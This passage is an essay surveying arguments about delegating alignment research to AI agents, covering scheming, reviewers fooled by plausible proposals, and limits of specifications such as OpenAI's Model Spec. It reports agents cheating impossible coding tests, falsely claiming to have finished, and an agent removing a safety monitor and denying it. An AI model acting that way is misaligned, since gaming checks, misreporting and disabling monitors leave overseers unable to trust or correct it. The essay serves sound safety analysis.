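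Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch how such a plan might work:

1. People build agents that can do experimental alignment research, and confirm that the agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. These agents and human researchers study the next, more capable generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming.
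3. If the estimate is low and trustworthy, people deploy the new generation, which helps to assess the one after it.
4. Once agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

The main reason to delegate alignment research to AI is speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will greatly accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, who would then run out of time. He also points out that people could first build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, before trying to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. This first step should be no harder, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align the weaker system, which could then help with the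 remaining work.

### A client who can't judge the expert

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, begins with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client doesn't know enough to understand why. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position. His argument comes to this:

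1. To ask for the right thing, a client has to know roughly what they need and what is possible.
2. To tell a real expert from a confident impostor, a client needs some expertise of their own. With AI, the equivalent of hiring an expert is deciding which behaviour to train or prompt.
3. A client without that knowledge often can't tell that the work has failed.
4. Trying again helps only if somebody notices the failure.
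5. People understand very little about how to align AI much smarter than themselves.
6. So they can't reliably get an AI to do it for them, and repeated attempts won't fix this.

In Wentworth's main example, someone asks GPT-3 whether people would be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague studies the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. The colleague was right about deception, but the answer still had nothing to do with whether the plan was good. Companies now train models to answer questions instead of just continuing text, so this mistake is less likely today, but Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

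Better interfaces could prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retells a story, which he thinks is about the B-52 bomber, in which pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the one for the flaps. Somebody fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever, but that person knew which mistake the pilots were making. Somebody designing a similar aid for alignment research would need to know in advance how people are likely to misunderstand the AI.

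Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the people who delegate the research to learn more about alignment themselves, particularly the alignment of systems much smarter than humans. He expects even partial knowledge to help. For instance, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to question GPT-3's answer. This seems right, but the learning uses up the human time that delegation was supposed to save.

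### Is checking easier than doing?

One reply is that people regularly succeed in delegating work they couldn't do themselves. A manager can often tell that a job is well done without knowing how to do it. A review posted beneath Wentworth's essay argues similarly that ideas are easier to understand than to invent. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, even someone who had solved alignment would fail to convince most of the people who mattered.

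The reviewer still had two worries. Developers can train an AI to explain its answers helpfully, but they can test this only on questions where they can judge the explanations, and the helpfulness might not carry over to alignment research. A reckless company might also ask its own AI for a safety plan, get a reckless one, and follow it.

Mathematicians certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, which shows how much easier checking a proof can be than finding one. However, they had an exact statement to check the proof against. Without one, people can check only the properties they think of and are able to test. Someone trying out a keyboard in a shop can confirm that every key works, but can't tell whether a year of typing on it will hurt their wrists.

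The idea of building an AI alignment researcher originated in Jan Leike's 2022 proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A commenter objected that an AI trained to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer will also learn to fool the reviewer. Suppose an AI writes 100 safety proposals, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer who accepts all the sound ones and rejects nine-tenths of the others will accept 10 sound proposals and 9 unsound ones. That is much better than choosing at random, but nearly half of the accepted proposals are still unsound. Training the AI on the reviewer's decisions makes this problem worse, because it rewards the 9 unsound proposals as much as the 10 sound ones.

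So the third premise is too strong as a claim about clients in general, but Wentworth's argument still works if people who judge alignment research miss enough of the serious errors. *TASTE* gives some reason to think they would. Before discussing pairs of proposals, the safety researchers in the study agreed about which was better only slightly more often than chance. This is also a problem for Wentworth's remedy, because those researchers were already the more expert kind of client.

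### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming. They are concerned about *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criterion of success. Some are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed. The whole plan depends on one of these harder tasks, deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable model.

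Researchers across a whole field can misjudge such questions for decades. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Human alignment researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to catch:

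- Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would tell the model taking the test what the test is for.
- A solution for superintelligent AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.
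- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence.

They add that agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.

There is plenty of evidence that agents make serious errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. The evidence that people will miss such errors is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are easy to catch now, and the experts who reviewed the two AI-written NeurIPS papers easily found the flaws. To find out what reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI assistance.

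People could also reach the wrong conclusion from research that contains no errors. Suppose they initially think the next model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1 percent.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the theory is wrong and the results are worthless. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times higher than 0.1%, even though every paper reported its findings correctly. In this example the shared theory is easy to spot, but in a large body of AI-written research, people may not know which assumptions the papers share. They could base the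 assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent picks the papers, they have to trust its choice.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

In most fields, mistakes like these eventually come to light because something goes wrong and people try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains why alignment may be different. More direct tests are often less safe. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is a very direct test but may kill the patient, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but the result may not hold for people.

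Research on making AI more capable has tests that are both fairly direct and fairly safe. Developers can try an idea for training a model and see whether the model's scores improve, even if it is hard to say whether the idea is good. If it fails, they lose time and money. The most direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned, however, would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternatives, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, are much less direct.

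Griffin worries that agents could improve AI's capabilities faster than its alignment because the feedback on capabilities is better. This doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable. Medicine deals with the same trade-off between safe tests and informative ones by moving in stages from cells to animals to small groups of volunteers. Griffin considers it a central question whether alignment research can find similar intermediate tests. People can already experiment safely on weaker models, but a method that works on those models may fail on a stronger one.

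### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can judge a large part of alignment research well. He divides research into three categories by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
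| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a safety plan that nobody can test yet would work |

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. This research has some advantages over biology or physics, because researchers can look inside AI models and run many experiments quickly. Anthropic's agents have since outperformed experienced researchers at reducing measurable alignment failures, which supports his optimism about this kind of research.

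He is much less confident about conceptual research, since philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about many of their oldest questions. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work. He suggests three main approaches.

The first is *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, two AIs could debate whether an argument is sound while a person judges the debate. Researchers can test such methods on questions whose answers they already know. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and check whether a method helps people find them.

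Researchers could also study how AI behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If they can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that a model can be trusted on level 3.

Finally, researchers could look at how a model reached its answer. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. A superintelligent Bob could have invented it, so the detective would need other evidence of whether he was honest. If researchers could tell from a model's internal workings that it was honestly trying to do good research, they could put more trust in work they couldn't fully judge.

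The proposal can sound circular, because building an AI that does conceptual research seems to require conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI physicist. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the general problem of evaluating AI's work, since they want to automate biology and other sciences. He admits that they may solve it too late, after AI has become dangerous.

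Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the methods will carry over to the hardest judgments. Debate and similar methods split a difficult question into easier ones, but some of the easier questions will still be fuzzy, and people have to combine the answers without overlooking assumptions the answers share. No one can directly measure whether good performance on level 2 has carried over to level 3, because that would require judging performance on level 3.

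Both sides agree that the experiments would be useful but disagree about how far to trust the extrapolation. Carlsmith only needs methods that can evaluate work at the level of the best human researchers, not work far beyond it. But he concedes that the case for trusting even this first AI researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also thinks failure is plausible, whether because people can't evaluate the research, the AI is scheming, or nobody puts in enough time and money.

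### The part nobody can write down

Different parts of the plan need very different specifications:

| Task | What people can check the work against |
|---|---|
| Reduce a known failure, such as flattery | A score, once somebody has decided what counts as flattery |
| Find out how a kind of training affects a model | Repeated experiments and new predictions |
| Find out whether debates help people judge research | Answers that the researchers kept back |
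| Decide whether a more capable model is safe to deploy | Indirect evidence from tests and weaker models |
| Decide what AI should do where people's values conflict | No agreed answer |

Agents can already do much of the work in the first two rows, and the third looks feasible. The last two require a specification that nobody has.

For deployment, the difficulty is checking whether a model meets the specification. "The model is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective" is a short sentence, and most people would agree that they want it to be true. Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also short, but no program can determine whether a model is scheming. Researchers therefore have to rely on proxy measures, such as how often the model lies in a test, and deciding how well these track scheming is again a fuzzy task.

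This goal is also much narrower than making AI do what people want. A model with no hidden objective could still misunderstand its users or serve some people at others' expense. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgment, limited attention, difficulty working out what would have happened otherwise, a lack of expertise to check specialist work, and plural and contested values. Better experiments might help with the first four, but when people want incompatible things, an experiment can at most show the results of each choice. An agent could suggest a compromise, but people would still have to decide whether to accept it.

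Delegation reduces the specification problem for the experimental part of alignment research, much as it does for other research with a measurable result. But when the task is to judge whether a new model is safe, delegation mostly moves the problem to whoever has to assess the evidence the AI agents produce.

### Relying on AI to understand what people mean

People could rely on AI to understand what they mean instead of trying to write everything down. Rich and Waters argued similarly in 1992 that an automatic programming system must make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of an incomplete request. OpenAI moved toward this approach on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave.

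OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec has five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section covers how models should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and developers, and then users, can direct the model within them.

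OpenAI doesn't want its models to act on their own idea of what is best. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version about two opposite risks. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will change their mind as their decision.

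Like TiCoder's questions, this leaves the decision to the user, and it works best when the user can recognise the right answer. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

A faithful expert would greatly help a client like the one in Wentworth's sketch by explaining that nobody can draw the seven lines, asking what they are for, and suggesting something else that would serve that purpose. It would also report failures that the client couldn't have noticed. But the client would still have to find such an expert, which is Wentworth's second premise. Someone who can't judge alignment research may also be unable to tell a model that faithfully pursues their intent from one that only appears to.

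Lopopolo (2026), in *Aligned to whom?*, describes an everyday version of this problem. He is an expert software engineer and has never been happy with how models write software by default, so he is reluctant to trust their defaults in accounting or law, where he couldn't spot the equivalent faults. People rely most on a model's judgment in the fields where they are least able to evaluate it.

Relying on a model's grasp of intent therefore assumes that developers have already solved a good part of alignment, because the model has to work out what people mean, aim to do it, and keep doing so in situations unlike its training. OpenAI doesn't claim to have achieved this, and has admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor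 and then denied it. In OpenAI's tests of older models against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance.

The approach can still be useful despite this assumption, because a model that usually understands its users can help with experiments whose results people check. Those experiments might help developers make the next model more faithful. But if people trust a model's safety research mainly because they think the model is faithful, they need a separate reason to believe that it is.

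### Could any statement of values be enough?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper first posted in December 2025, argues that no formal statement of human values can be enough by itself to keep AI aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. This applies to written principles such as OpenAI's as well as to reward functions and values that a model learns from human choices. The argument combines three ideas from philosophy:

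- Facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of their choice looks the same in each case.
- Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there may be no common scale on which to weigh them. A set of principles can tell a model to be both helpful and harmless, but that only states the conflict.
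- AI changes the world in ways that alter what the words mean. When people first asked for "transparency", a clear explanation may have seemed enough. Once a model can give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, people have to distinguish clarity from accuracy.

Spizzirri argues that solving one of these problems requires solving the others. For example, developers can learn values from people's choices only if those choices are consistent, but conflicting values make them inconsistent. Weighting the values would remove the inconsistency, but developers can't determine the right weights from facts about people's choices.

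One objection is that the statement doesn't have to be final, because developers can revise it, as OpenAI did in October, when they learn more or the world changes. Spizzirri replies that revising it only produces "a moving trap", because each new version has the same three weaknesses and AI will change the world again.

The reply shows that revision will never produce a perfect statement, but people may not need one. Laws also rest on contested values and go out of date, yet they can work tolerably well if people notice and fix the worst problems. Spizzirri allows that partial specifications, revised over time, may work in practice. He would rather have AI develop values through interaction than follow a fixed list, but he acknowledges that people would still have to specify the training environment and what counts as success.

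People can revise a specification only if they notice its faults while they can still change the AI that follows it. OpenAI's Spec tries to provide for this by telling models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Developers can improve most of the other instructions after a mistake, but they may not be able to improve this one if a very capable model doesn't follow it.
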